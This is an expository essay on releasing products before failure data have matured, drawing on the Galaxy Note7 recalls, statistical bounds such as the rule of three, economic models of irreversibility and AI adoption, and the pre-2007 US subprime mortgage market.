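# Releasing products before their failure data has matured: incentives and reversibility in lending, software and AI

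## Why failure data arrives late and what can be undone

Failure data show how often and how soon a product goes wrong in use. They build up only as people use the product, so lenders, software companies, drug makers and AI developers all have to make release decisions with incomplete data. How much this matters depends on how slowly failures appear and what the maker can still put right once they do.

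In September 2016, Samsung Electronics had to decide whether to ship replacements for a phone that was catching fire. The Galaxy Note7 had gone on sale on 19 August. By 1 September Samsung knew of 35 cases worldwide, and it stopped sales. Laboratory scans of some faulty phones showed a protrusion in batteries from one supplier, its affiliate Samsung SDI, and no pronounced bulge in batteries from the other. According to the Wall Street Journal's later reconstruction, which eWeek summarised, the scans were not "a definitive answer" and nobody could explain the bulges. Consumerist's *The Inside Story Of How Samsung Botched The Galaxy Note 7 Recall* (2016) recounts that mobile carriers and customers were pressing for a remedy. Samsung acted on the most likely explanation, that the Samsung SDI batteries were at fault. It announced a formal recall on 15 September and a few days later, with the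 permission of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), began handing out phones with the other supplier's battery.

The replacement phones caught fire too. The second recall, on 13 October, covered about 1.9 million phones in the United States. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) lists 96 reports of overheating, 23 of them new since the first recall, along with 13 reports of burns and 47 of property damage. The scans had correctly shown a problem with the first battery, which had too little room inside its pouch. The second battery had a different fault, sharp burrs left by bad welds, which appeared only when production ramped up to replace the first battery, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by MacDailyNews (2017). Samsung's executives later said they had no reason to expect trouble from the new phones. They may be right, but the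 absence of a bulge was evidence only against the first fault, and the new phones had barely been used.

Handing over the replacements was a *release*, the act of providing a product, a loan or an AI model to people outside the team that made it. Use inside the company is *internal deployment*. A *failure signal* is an observation that suggests a released product is defective, such as a missed payment, a crash report or a scorched phone. The *lag* is the time from release until a failure becomes visible. Monitoring data are *mature* when they are old enough that most of the failures that will occur have appeared. *Reversibility* is how far the maker can undo the release.

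Failure data arrives late partly because failures take time to develop. A weld takes time to pierce a separator, and a borrower takes time to run out of money. People then need time to notice a failure and report it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which mines social media for accounts of harm from AI, notes that this method is faster than expert revisions of harm categories, which take months or years, but still has to wait until the people affected choose to speak. Some failures give no signal to the people watching. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. One independent researcher compiled that sample from incidents that had become public, so the percentage is a poor guide to AI failures in general, though silent failures do occur.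 Bajaj's examples include Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, in use from 1999. Auditors treated its output as the truth, so its false discrepancies looked like theft and led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters.

### How much of the failure rate shows early

Suppose that a share $p$ of units will fail sooner or later, and that by time $t$ after release a fraction $F(t)$ of those failures has appeared. The share of all units that have visibly failed is then

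$$p \times F(t).$$

Statisticians call this a mixture cure model. The name comes from medicine, where the "cured" are patients who will never relapse. *A General Approach for Cure Models in Survival Analysis* (2017) sets out the general form, which has one term for whether a subject ever fails and another for when. The model suits lending well because, as *The zero-inflated cure rate regression model* (2015) explains, most bank customers never default, whereas a standard survival curve assumes that everyone eventually does.

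Suppose 100 of 1,000 loans will eventually default, and the time to default follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months. The share of those defaults that have appeared after $t$ months is then $F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/24}$. After three months, about 12 have appeared, so a lender who takes the visible 1.2% as the default rate underestimates it by a factor of more than eight. Half of the defaults appear within about 17 months, but it takes about 55 months for 90% to appear. Real defaults do not follow this curve exactly, but any curve that rises slowly at first leads to the same kind of underestimate.

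With fewer loans, the early count is close to useless. In a pool of 100 loans with the same 10% eventual default rate, the expected number of defaults after three months is 1.2, compared with 2.4 in a pool with twice that rate. By chance, the good pool has two or more early defaults about 33% of the time, and the bad pool has one or none about 32% of the time. An investor who rejected every pool with two or more early defaults would therefore misjudge about a third of the good pools and a third of the bad ones. If the investor instead waited for every default to appear and rejected pools with 15 or more, each mistake would happen only 7 or 8% of the time.

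More loans would help if the investor knows $F$. With 1,000 in each pool, the expected counts are 12 and 24, which are much easier to tell apart. But the count at three months depends only on the product of $p$ and $F$. A pool in which 20% of borrowers will default after an average of 48 months also shows about 12 defaults per 1,000 loans at that age. However many loans are added, that count alone cannot distinguish this pool from one in which half as many borrowers will default, twice as fast. Longer observation would distinguish them, and data from older pools might too, if the new borrowers resemble the old ones. Examining the loans that are still being paid would not settle the question. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) notes that whether a given subject will ever fail is a latent property, which nobody observes directly.

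### When nothing has failed yet

Often the record at release contains no failures of the kind that matters. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 what such a record is worth, and Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, passed their "rule of three" on to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for new operations. If each of $n$ independent units fails with probability $p$, the chance that none fails is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the 95% upper bound:

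$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 300 units fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations that had reported no catastrophic blood vessel injuries, and found that the true injury rate could still be as high as 0.4% for the largest series and 12% for the smallest.

The rule as it stands bounds the rate of failures that could have shown up by now. If a unit's chance of eventually failing is $p$, its chance of having visibly failed by age $t$ is $p \times F(t)$, so dividing the bound by $F(t)$ gives a bound on the eventual rate of roughly $3/(n\,F(t))$. At three months, with $F$ at 0.12, the same 300 units without a failure allow an eventual failure rate as high as about 8.5%. To get back to 1% at that age, the lender would need about 2,550 loans without a failure. With the lags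 of the loan example, the figures change with age as follows.

| Months since release | F(t) | Defaults visible, out of 100 to come | Upper bound on the eventual rate after no failures in 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 12 | 8.5% |
| 6 | 0.22 | 22 | 4.5% |
| 12 | 0.39 | 39 | 2.5% |
| 24 | 0.63 | 63 | 1.6% |
| 48 | 0.86 | 86 | 1.1% |

Drug regulators specify the period that a safety claim covers. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline for long-term medicines, *Population Exposure* (1995), 100 patients who take a drug for at least a year without a serious adverse event give reasonable assurance that the one-year incidence is no more than 3%. This is the rule of three applied to a fixed period, so it gives no assurance about the second year. According to the guideline, most adverse reactions begin within the first few months, which makes $F$ rise quickly, but the one-year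 group is needed because some serious reactions may appear only after six months.

An upper bound is a worst case, so it makes a bad forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who adopt 95% bounds to be conservative may find that this backfires when they use the numbers in a later decision. It recommends basing the estimate on everything already known. A lender whose last ten pools of similar loans each lost 2% has little reason to plan for 8.5% on the eleventh. But a lender could object that past pools are useful only to the extent that the new loans resemble them, and a new product differs in ways the old data don't cover.

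Samsung would have needed a very large test to catch the fires in its replacement Note7 phones before release. SamMobile, relaying Reuters, reported that Samsung had distributed 1.47 million replacement phones and knew of 119 devices involved in fires. Even if all 119 were replacements, which the report leaves unclear, the rate was one reported fire in about 12,000 phones. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fire, Samsung would have had to run about 37,000 replacement phones for as long and as roughly as their owners did, and it had little more than two weeks. Its later investigation took 700 engineers and months of testing on more than 200,000 phones, according to Samsung's *Our safety promise*. A large test on early batteries could still have missed the welding defect, because the defect began when production volume rose.

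For AI models, testing often differs from use more in the number of requests than in the length of time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless answers are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion requests. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolate from the worst queries. Their forecasts held up over as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. However, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives, for any given way of scoring harm, a rate below which finding no harm is uninformative in any test of practical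 size.

How much risk a clean test record rules out also depends on what the model is allowed to do after release. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that fails all ten test attempts at each of the four steps in a dangerous task. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at any step in real use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

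### What a withdrawal can undo

Late evidence matters less if the maker can act on it. A *withdrawal* takes a released product out of use. It is a recall when the maker must fetch copies back or repair them, and a rollback when the maker returns software to an earlier version. Reversibility consists of three abilities: stopping further use, recovering the copies, and repairing the harm already done. A maker may have any one of these without the others.

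Samsung was unusually able to stop people from using the Note7. Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017) describes how the company sent owners 23 million text messages and worked with carriers to release a series of updates that restricted the phones until they no longer worked. More than 96% of the 3 million phones had come back by late January 2017, whereas a former executive director of the CPSC told Consumerist that recalls often retrieve fewer than half of the products. The updates mattered most for the phones that never came back, up to 120,000 of them, but neither the updates nor the recall helped the people who had been burned.

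How much can be undone varies by product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off in a minute and has no outside copies to recall. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, and money can repay the cost of a ticket. The Post Office could correct or replace Horizon, but that would not give a sub-postmaster back the years after a wrongful conviction. A lender can buy back a loan that it has sold, but the borrower is still just as deep in debt. A developer that publishes an AI model's trained parameters for anyone to download cannot switch off or recall the copies.

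Harm accumulates until somebody notices it, so an off switch is much more useful when a failure appears within an hour than when it stays hidden for years. The switch stops further damage but doesn't repair the damage already done. *Staged release*, in which a product goes to a small group first and to more people as monitoring data come in, limits the harm in the meantime, but only if failures appear before the next stage begins.

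### Why sellers go ahead

Delaying a release has value because the seller can decide after learning more, which economists call the option value of waiting. But a product earns nothing until it is on sale, and competition adds to the pressure to release early. *Samsung Said to Have Hurried Out Galaxy Note 7* (Reisinger, 2016) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Samsung's executives expected a dull iPhone that autumn and moved the Note7's launch to 3 August, ten days earlier than the previous year's. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2016) that September said companies very often shorten testing periods to get important devices to market, though he was only guessing that this had happened with the Note7.

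Samsung paid for its own recall, but the incentive to release early is stronger when someone else bears the costs, as when a lender sells a loan and the buyer takes the loss. It is stronger still when people inside or around the company are paid by volume. In the loan example, a broker paid a fee for each signed loan has collected 1,000 fees by the time 12 defaults are visible.

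## When waiting is worth its cost

Economists worked out in the 1970s why an irreversible decision should meet a higher standard than a reversible one. Acting irreversibly means giving up the chance to use information that arrives later, and that chance is valuable even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this idea to the development of natural areas. Leaving a valley untouched for ten years preserves the choice of whether to turn it into a reservoir, while flooding it now removes that choice. Arrow and Fisher therefore deducted the value of the lost choice from the benefits of development.

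*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. It proves that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average and picks the option with the highest total will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Averaging combines good and bad news into one figure, so it misses that a planner who waits can build the road only if the news is good and otherwise keep the forest.

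Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the corresponding rule for investors, who should go ahead only when waiting costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring. The rule is less secure when the investor also chooses how much to invest, because the 1974 results cover only all-or-nothing projects and benefits proportional to a project's size. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for delay holds more widely than economists had recognised. It fails for people with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, who want a steady income and are reluctant to give up some now for more later.

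### A worked example

Suppose a product earns 10 in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of being defective. A defect becomes visible at the end of the first period. It does harm worth 30 in the first period of use and, unless the seller withdraws the product, 300 afterwards. The calculations ignore discounting and count all harm, whoever bears it.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
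| Release now, withdraw if defective | (10 − 0.1 × 30) + 0.9 × 10 | 16 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 20 − 0.1 × (30 + 300) | −13 |
| Wait one period, then release if sound | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Release to 1% now, then to everyone if sound | 0.01 × 7 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 290 | about 8.8 |

In Bernanke's terms, deferring costs 7, the first period's earnings minus its expected harm. If the seller cannot withdraw the product, the information is worth 29, because it removes a 10% chance of losing 290 in the second period (300 of harm minus 10 of earnings). Waiting therefore leaves the seller 22 better off. If the seller can withdraw the product, the information is just as useful after release as before it, so waiting costs 7 and gains nothing.

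A product that the seller can withdraw is worth releasing at once if the chance of a defect is below one in three. If the seller can't withdraw it, the chance has to be below about one in 32. At a 5% chance of a defect, an irreversible release has an expected value of 3.5, while waiting has an expected value of 9.5. A seller who compared releasing only with never releasing would go ahead, which is the error Henry described.

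Most withdrawals are partial. If the seller can stop a share $w$ of later use, an immediate release is worth $16 - 29(1-w)$, which exceeds the 9 from waiting only when $w$ is above about 76%. A recall that stops half of later use, which is better than many recalls achieve, makes the release worth only 1.5.

Waiting is worth 9 only if the seller can learn whether the product has the defect without releasing it, for example from laboratory tests or someone else's similar product. If the defect shows only in use, a seller who waits faces the same risk a period later, with less time left to earn. An irreversible release to everyone still loses 13, so the best choice without a pilot is never to release. A pilot with 1% of users raises the value from zero to about 8.8, even though the seller cannot get those copies back. Each further percentage point lowers the value by 0.22, so the pilot should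 be only just large enough to reveal the defect. It must also run for long enough, since a three-month pilot of the loans in the previous section would reveal only about 12% of the eventual defaults.

If the seller bears only a fifth of the harm, the irreversible release is worth 20 − 0.1 × 66, or 13.4, to the seller. That is more than the 9 from waiting, so the seller goes ahead, and everyone else can expect to lose a total of 26.4. The seller would prefer to wait only if it bore more than a third of the harm. Better information about the defect rate would not change this choice much, since the seller already knows the odds.

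### Whether time or use brings the answer

Recent models of AI adoption support opposite conclusions about delay, largely because their assumptions about how people learn of harm differ. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely.

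In their model, a sector should switch when

$$\text{extra output now} > \mu \times \lambda \times \eta \times \text{loss from being stuck after a disaster}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. All of the delay in the model comes from irreversibility. If every sector can switch back, $\eta$ is zero and so is the right-hand side, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one.

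In one numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and in almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher. By Bayes' rule, the perceived chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

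In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, but only if the harm it could do exceeds its output. They assume that harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes distant output matter more, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. When the harm is small, faster growth speeds up adoption. The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, since the starting probability is twice the median answer about existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

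In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns only through the passage of time, at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early adoption might help people learn.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning of this kind "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use. His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses what share $x$ of possible use to allow. If the technology is harmful, the harm comes to light with probability $x$, so wider use gives a better test. When the planner sees no harm, the probability that the technology is harmful falls from $\mu$ to

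$$\frac{\mu(1-x)}{\mu(1-x) + (1-\mu)}.$$

Under this assumption, the 1% pilot in the worked example would be almost useless. If the product had a defect, the pilot would have only a 1% chance of finding it, and a clean result would lower the chance of a defect from 10% to 9.9%. A pilot is worthwhile only if a small group of users can reveal what a large group would.

To see how the two kinds of learning differ, suppose that full use brings benefits of 10 per period, and damage of 100 per period if the technology is harmful. With no discounting and a lab test that never misses, the best share of use in the first period is as follows:

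| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| 11% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 11%, a single period of use does more expected harm than good. If the planner can reverse the decision, full use is still worthwhile because it settles whether to continue. If not, some use is still better than none. At 8%, where the technology looks worthwhile on average, irreversibility instead makes the planner hold back. Lab learning never gives a reason to adopt sooner. Two formulas in the January 2024 draft of Gans's paper do not follow from the expected values before them, but solving those expressions directly gives the pattern he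 reports.

Gans's argument for speed assumes that full use reveals the harm within one period, which doesn't happen when failure data arrive late. In the reversible case above, full use is worthwhile up to an 18% chance of harm. If full use exposes a harmful technology in the first period only 12% of the time, that limit falls to about 10.6%, just above the 10% that applies when there is nothing to learn.

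How much a company can learn before release depends on the product. Gans thinks lab learning works where test conditions resemble real use, as with drugs and building materials, and works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Loans are an extreme case of learning by use, because defaults can only happen after the money is lent. A lender that holds back can still learn from defaults on its competitors' loans.

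### Who decides and who pays

A company usually decides when to release its product but bears only part of the harm the product causes, while a planner would weigh all of it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) examines how approval, withdrawal orders and liability can bring the company's decision closer to the planner's. In the paper's model, testing before release costs money for as long as it lasts. Learning after release costs nothing extra, but a bad product does harm while it remains in use.

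The planner starts with some belief that the product is good and revises it as evidence arrives. The best policy has three thresholds. The planner abandons the product if the belief falls below the first during testing, releases it if the belief rises above the second, and withdraws it after release if the belief falls below the third. The withdrawal threshold is never above the release threshold, so evidence too weak to justify releasing a product can still justify keeping it on the market. Before release, the planner can keep testing without exposing the public, whereas withdrawing a released product ends both its benefits and the flow of information.

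The company in the model earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, because customers cannot understand or react to the evidence. Without regulation, it releases the product immediately without testing and never withdraws it. This result follows from the assumption about customers. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that a company whose sales fell after bad news would have another reason to be careful. Samsung's customers could see burning phones on the news, and the company withdrew the Note7 twice.

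Liability can correct the company's incentives. If a good product benefits only the company, the company will make the same choices as the planner when it must pay for all the harm a bad product causes. But a vaccine also protects people who never buy it, and its maker cannot charge them. A maker that is liable for all of the harm but collects only some of the benefit gives up on testing too soon and withdraws the product too readily. Henry and colleagues find that the best level of liability in such cases is below the full harm.

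A withdrawal order can take a product off the market at the same point as liability would, but the two affect the company differently before release. Under a withdrawal order, the company keeps its income until the order comes, so it has more to gain from reaching the market and will test for longer. If testing is cheap, it also releases on weaker evidence. When a product brings large benefits to outsiders, Henry and colleagues recommend dropping liability and setting lenient standards for approval and withdrawal. When those benefits are small, they recommend keeping approval and withdrawal at the planner's thresholds and adding liability. Without liability, companies would keep testing poor products in the hope of a lucky run of results.

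They compare these recommendations with actual regulation. They argue that aircraft makers face liability and a fairly light approval process, citing the 394 days the Boeing 737 MAX took from first flight to certification. They class aviation as an industry with moderate benefits to outsiders, but this ranking is their judgement rather than a measurement. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, so even if regulators behave as the model predicts, that is weak evidence that the regulators have chosen well.

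The model assumes that withdrawal is free and stops the harm. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities, such as company mergers, that are expensive to undo and produce information only once they are under way. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider an approval. In later work on emerging technologies, Gans concludes that rules applied after the fact, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many situations. Liability can hardly work better when the harm is too large for the company to pay for, or when it appears after the company has closed.

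### Piloting before committing

A business that adopts AI also has to choose between committing and waiting, and its own money is at risk. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait a period to see how much AI improves. Deployment earns income immediately, but the company cannot recover the installation cost. The company gains more from later improvements when it can easily replace parts of the system, such as the underlying model.

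A pilot in this model earns nothing at first, but it teaches the company how to use AI, which makes a later deployment more valuable. The company can still walk away. A pilot is better than waiting if the expected gain from that skill, discounted to the present, exceeds the pilot's cost. In one of Tewari's numerical examples, where the installed system captures 20% of future improvement, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and piloting 0.117. If the system captures 80%, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice, while the values of waiting and piloting stay the same.

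Faster expected progress can be a reason to put off full deployment, because it raises the value of the systems a company could buy next year, and a rigid system bought today would benefit little from that progress. Greater uncertainty about progress is also a reason to wait and run pilots, because a company that hasn't committed can take advantage of a good outcome and ignore a bad one.

In Tewari's model, a pilot builds skill rather than searching for defects, and the model leaves out harm to third parties. His reason for piloting therefore differs from the one in the worked example. He accounts for competition only by subtracting a fixed cost from the value of waiting and piloting, without modelling what competitors do. He describes the numbers as illustrative. Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI.

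### When a rival may get there first

Waiting is worth less to a seller who may lose the market in the meantime. If a rival takes the whole market with probability $r$ while the seller in the worked example waits, waiting is worth $9(1-r)$ to the seller. A seller who bears half of the harm values an irreversible release at 3.5, so it waits unless $r$ is above 61%. A seller who bears all of the harm does not release, however strong the competition is, because the release is worth −13. But if the chance of a defect is only 5%, even that seller releases without waiting when $r$ is above about 63%.

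If the first seller to release takes the whole market, a seller should keep improving a product only while the percentage gain in its value exceeds the chance that a rival releases first. Another month of testing that raises the product's value by 3% is worth doing if the chance of a rival releasing first that month is 2%, but not if it is 5%. The same comparison applies to a software company looking for bugs or an AI developer running safety tests, insofar as releasing second would lose them the market.

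In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) study this problem among scientists competing for priority. Each researcher has a breakthrough in private and then decides how long to develop it before making it public, without knowing whether a competitor already has the same result. With two evenly matched researchers, the game has a single equilibrium, in which the time each spends developing an idea depends on how breakthroughs arrive and how quickly further work improves them. Making researchers better at finding ideas affects quality differently from making them better at developing ideas. Faster discovery makes it more likely that a competitor is close behind, while better development changes how much an extra month's work adds.

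Competition can remove most of an investor's reason to wait. In the standard model, as Tewari presents it, a lone investor should wait until the project is worth $\beta/(\beta-1)$ times its cost, where $\beta$ depends on the discount rate and on the growth rate and volatility of the project's value. With Tewari's discount rate of 10% and growth rate of 2.5%, that multiple is about 1.5 if annual volatility is 10% and about 2.4 if it is 30%. Two investors with the same known costs cannot wait that long if the first to invest takes everything. If one plans to invest at 2.4 times cost, the other does better by investing slightly earlier, and each has a reason to plan to invest before the other until the project is worth little more than its cost.

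*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment on how competition affects when people invest. Participants watched the value of an opportunity rise and fall at random, and each had a private cost of taking it. The first to invest received the full value minus that cost, and the others got nothing. Participants invested at much lower values when they faced competitors than when they played alone. Changing how the value moved had a clear effect on people playing alone but little effect on those in competition, presumably because competition had already removed most of the reason to wait. The participant with the lowest cost usually invested first. Investing could not hurt anyone outside the game, so the experiment does not show whether people would take the same risks with others' safety.

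Rivalry can also slow companies down. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* describes an equilibrium in which two similar companies invest later than a single company would. Each may hold back because investing would start a race that leaves both worse off. This restraint depends on each company expecting the other to hold back too.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied whether haste lowers quality in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit these structures in the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of their quality. Hill and Stein estimated how promising each structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and researchers finished them faster and at lower quality.

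One objection is that important proteins may be harder to work on. Hill and Stein checked this by looking separately at researchers whose jobs gave them less reason to publish first. Among those researchers, the link between a structure's promise and lower quality was weaker. Difficulty alone would have affected both groups, so the comparison suggests that the race to publish caused part of the loss in quality.

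## US subprime mortgages sold before borrowers could default, 2001 to 2007

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit records or little money for a down payment. Their share of new US mortgage lending grew from 6% early in the 2000s to 20% in 2006, according to *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, 2013). Most subprime lenders planned to sell their loans soon after making them and use the proceeds to make more, which is called *originate-to-distribute* lending. The buyers pooled thousands of loans and sold investors securities that paid out of the borrowers' monthly payments, a process called securitisation.

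The relevant release is the sale to investors, which transfers the *loan exposure*, meaning that the buyer loses money if the borrower stops paying. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that dominate the market for ordinary US mortgages, insure investors against default on the loans they package. Private issuers of subprime securities gave no such insurance. The share of all subprime and Alt-A loans that they securitised rose from less than half in 2001 to over 80% by 2006. Alt-A borrowers had better credit records than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of income.

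### How a loan reached investors

A borrower often applied through a mortgage broker, who found a lender and collected a fee the day the borrower signed. Many lenders paid the broker extra if the borrower accepted a higher interest rate than the lender required. The lender financed the loan with short-term bank credit and then sold the loan to an issuer, often an investment bank, usually for slightly more than the borrower owed. The issuer pooled the loans, divided the claims on each pool into classes that absorbed losses in a fixed order, paid rating agencies to grade the classes, and sold them to investors. A servicing company collected the borrower's payments.

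| Party | Source of income | When the income arrived | Exposure to a later default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Fee for each signed loan | At closing | Little or none |
| Lender | Fees and a sale price above the loan amount | At closing and at sale | Loans it had to buy back, and anything it kept |
| Issuer | Fees and a margin on the securities | When it sold the securities | Any securities it kept |
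| Rating agency | Fee from the issuer | Around the time of issue | None directly |
| Servicer | Yearly share of the unpaid balance | As long as the loan lasted | Lost fees and extra work |
| Investor | Interest and repayments | Over several years | Most of the loss |

Lenders and issuers sometimes kept some of the risk. Elul (2015) notes in *Securitization and Mortgage Default* that issuers often kept servicing loans they had sold, or held senior securities backed by them. But the broker and the lender earned most of their income from a loan within months.

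Adelino, Wei and Zhao (2025), in *Screen More, Sell Later*, measured how quickly about 8.5 million privately securitised loans from 2002 to 2007 were made and sold. Lenders took an average of 29 days to close a loan after the application, and the loan entered a security an average of 14 weeks later. US borrowers usually owe their first payment on the first day of the second month after closing, and researchers commonly count a loan as in default once the borrower has missed two payments. A borrower who never made a payment would reach that point about 13 to 17 weeks after closing, around the time the average loan reached investors.

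### How rising prices hid weak loans

Most borrowers who eventually defaulted made some payments first. They had savings to draw on, and many had loans with a low fixed rate for the first two or three years. When their money ran out, the outcome depended on the price of the house.

Suppose a borrower buys a house for $200,000 with $190,000 of debt and loses her job a year later. If the house's price has risen by 10%, she can sell it for $220,000, pay selling costs of 6%, and have $206,800 to repay the debt. The lender then records the loan as repaid early. If the price has not changed, the sale brings in $188,000 after costs, which is $2,000 too little. If it has fallen by 5%, she is $11,400 short and will probably default. The borrower and the loan are the same in each case, so the repayment record of a pool of loans that has only been through rising prices gives little evidence of how the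 pool would perform if prices fell.

Refinancing hid weak loans in a similar way. A struggling borrower whose house had gained value could take out a new mortgage to repay the old one. The old loan then counted as repaid, and the new one started with a clean record. Borrowers also had less equity to absorb a fall in prices. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues found that, among subprime loans that reported all of the debt on the house, average debt rose from 85% of the house's value in 2001 to 95% in 2006. Lenders had received an earlier warning in the late 1990s, when subprime loans defaulted faster than expected. They briefly cut back, but house prices kept rising, interest rates fell, and the market recovered.

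Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, compared loans by the year lenders made them. After adjusting for differences in borrowers, loan terms and economic conditions, including house prices, they found that loan quality fell for six years in a row before the crisis. Rapid house price growth between 2003 and 2005 hid the decline, but they concluded that analysts could have detected it well before the crisis.

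Warning signs appeared later in the unadjusted figures. In Adelino, Wei and Zhao's sample, 4.9% of the loans made in 2002 defaulted within 15 months, compared with 13.5% of those made in 2007. But the 15-month record for a loan made in December 2005 wasn't complete until March 2007. An analyst who wanted to assess the loans sooner had to estimate how much of their good performance was due to house prices.

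Some people in the market apparently saw the risk. According to Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), Demyanyk and Van Hemert also found that, long before the crisis, interest rates on loans with small down payments partly reflected the coming rise in defaults. An investor who receives a higher rate for a known risk may be making a reasonable bet. The incentive problem is more serious if lenders were making loans worse in ways that investors could not see.

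### The dispute over the 620 credit score

A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to spend money checking the borrower. This is hard to test because lenders choose which loans to sell, so sold and kept loans may differ in ways unrelated to those checks. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) looked for a point at which loans suddenly became easier to sell while the borrowers stayed almost the same. They chose 620 on the FICO scale, the standard US credit score.

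People with credit scores of 619 and 620 have almost the same credit history. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues argued that investors followed a rule of thumb that made loans at 620 and above easier to sell. If lenders therefore checked those applicants less, loans just above 620 would default more often than loans just below it, even though a higher score normally means less risk. Keys and colleagues found that subprime loans with little documentation defaulted about 10 to 25% more often just above 620 than just below it. Adelino, Wei and Zhao found the same jump in their own data. After they controlled for everything recorded about the borrower and the loan, the default rate was about 1.4 percentage points higher just above 620.

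Bubb and Kaufman accept that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but dispute the cause. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of borrowers with scores above 660, a comprehensive review between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed review below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance, and both companies built the cutoffs into the software that most lenders used to assess applications. Neither company refused loans below 620. Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders checked applicants below 620 more closely because they were following the guidelines and the software, whether or not they meant to sell the loan.

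Bubb and Kaufman show with a simple model that a lender who keeps every loan can also have good reason to use a cutoff. A close check costs a fixed amount $c$, as a share of the loan, and exposes a fraction $s$ of the applicants who would default. If a defaulter repays nothing, the check is worthwhile when the chance of default $d$ satisfies

$$d \times s > c.$$

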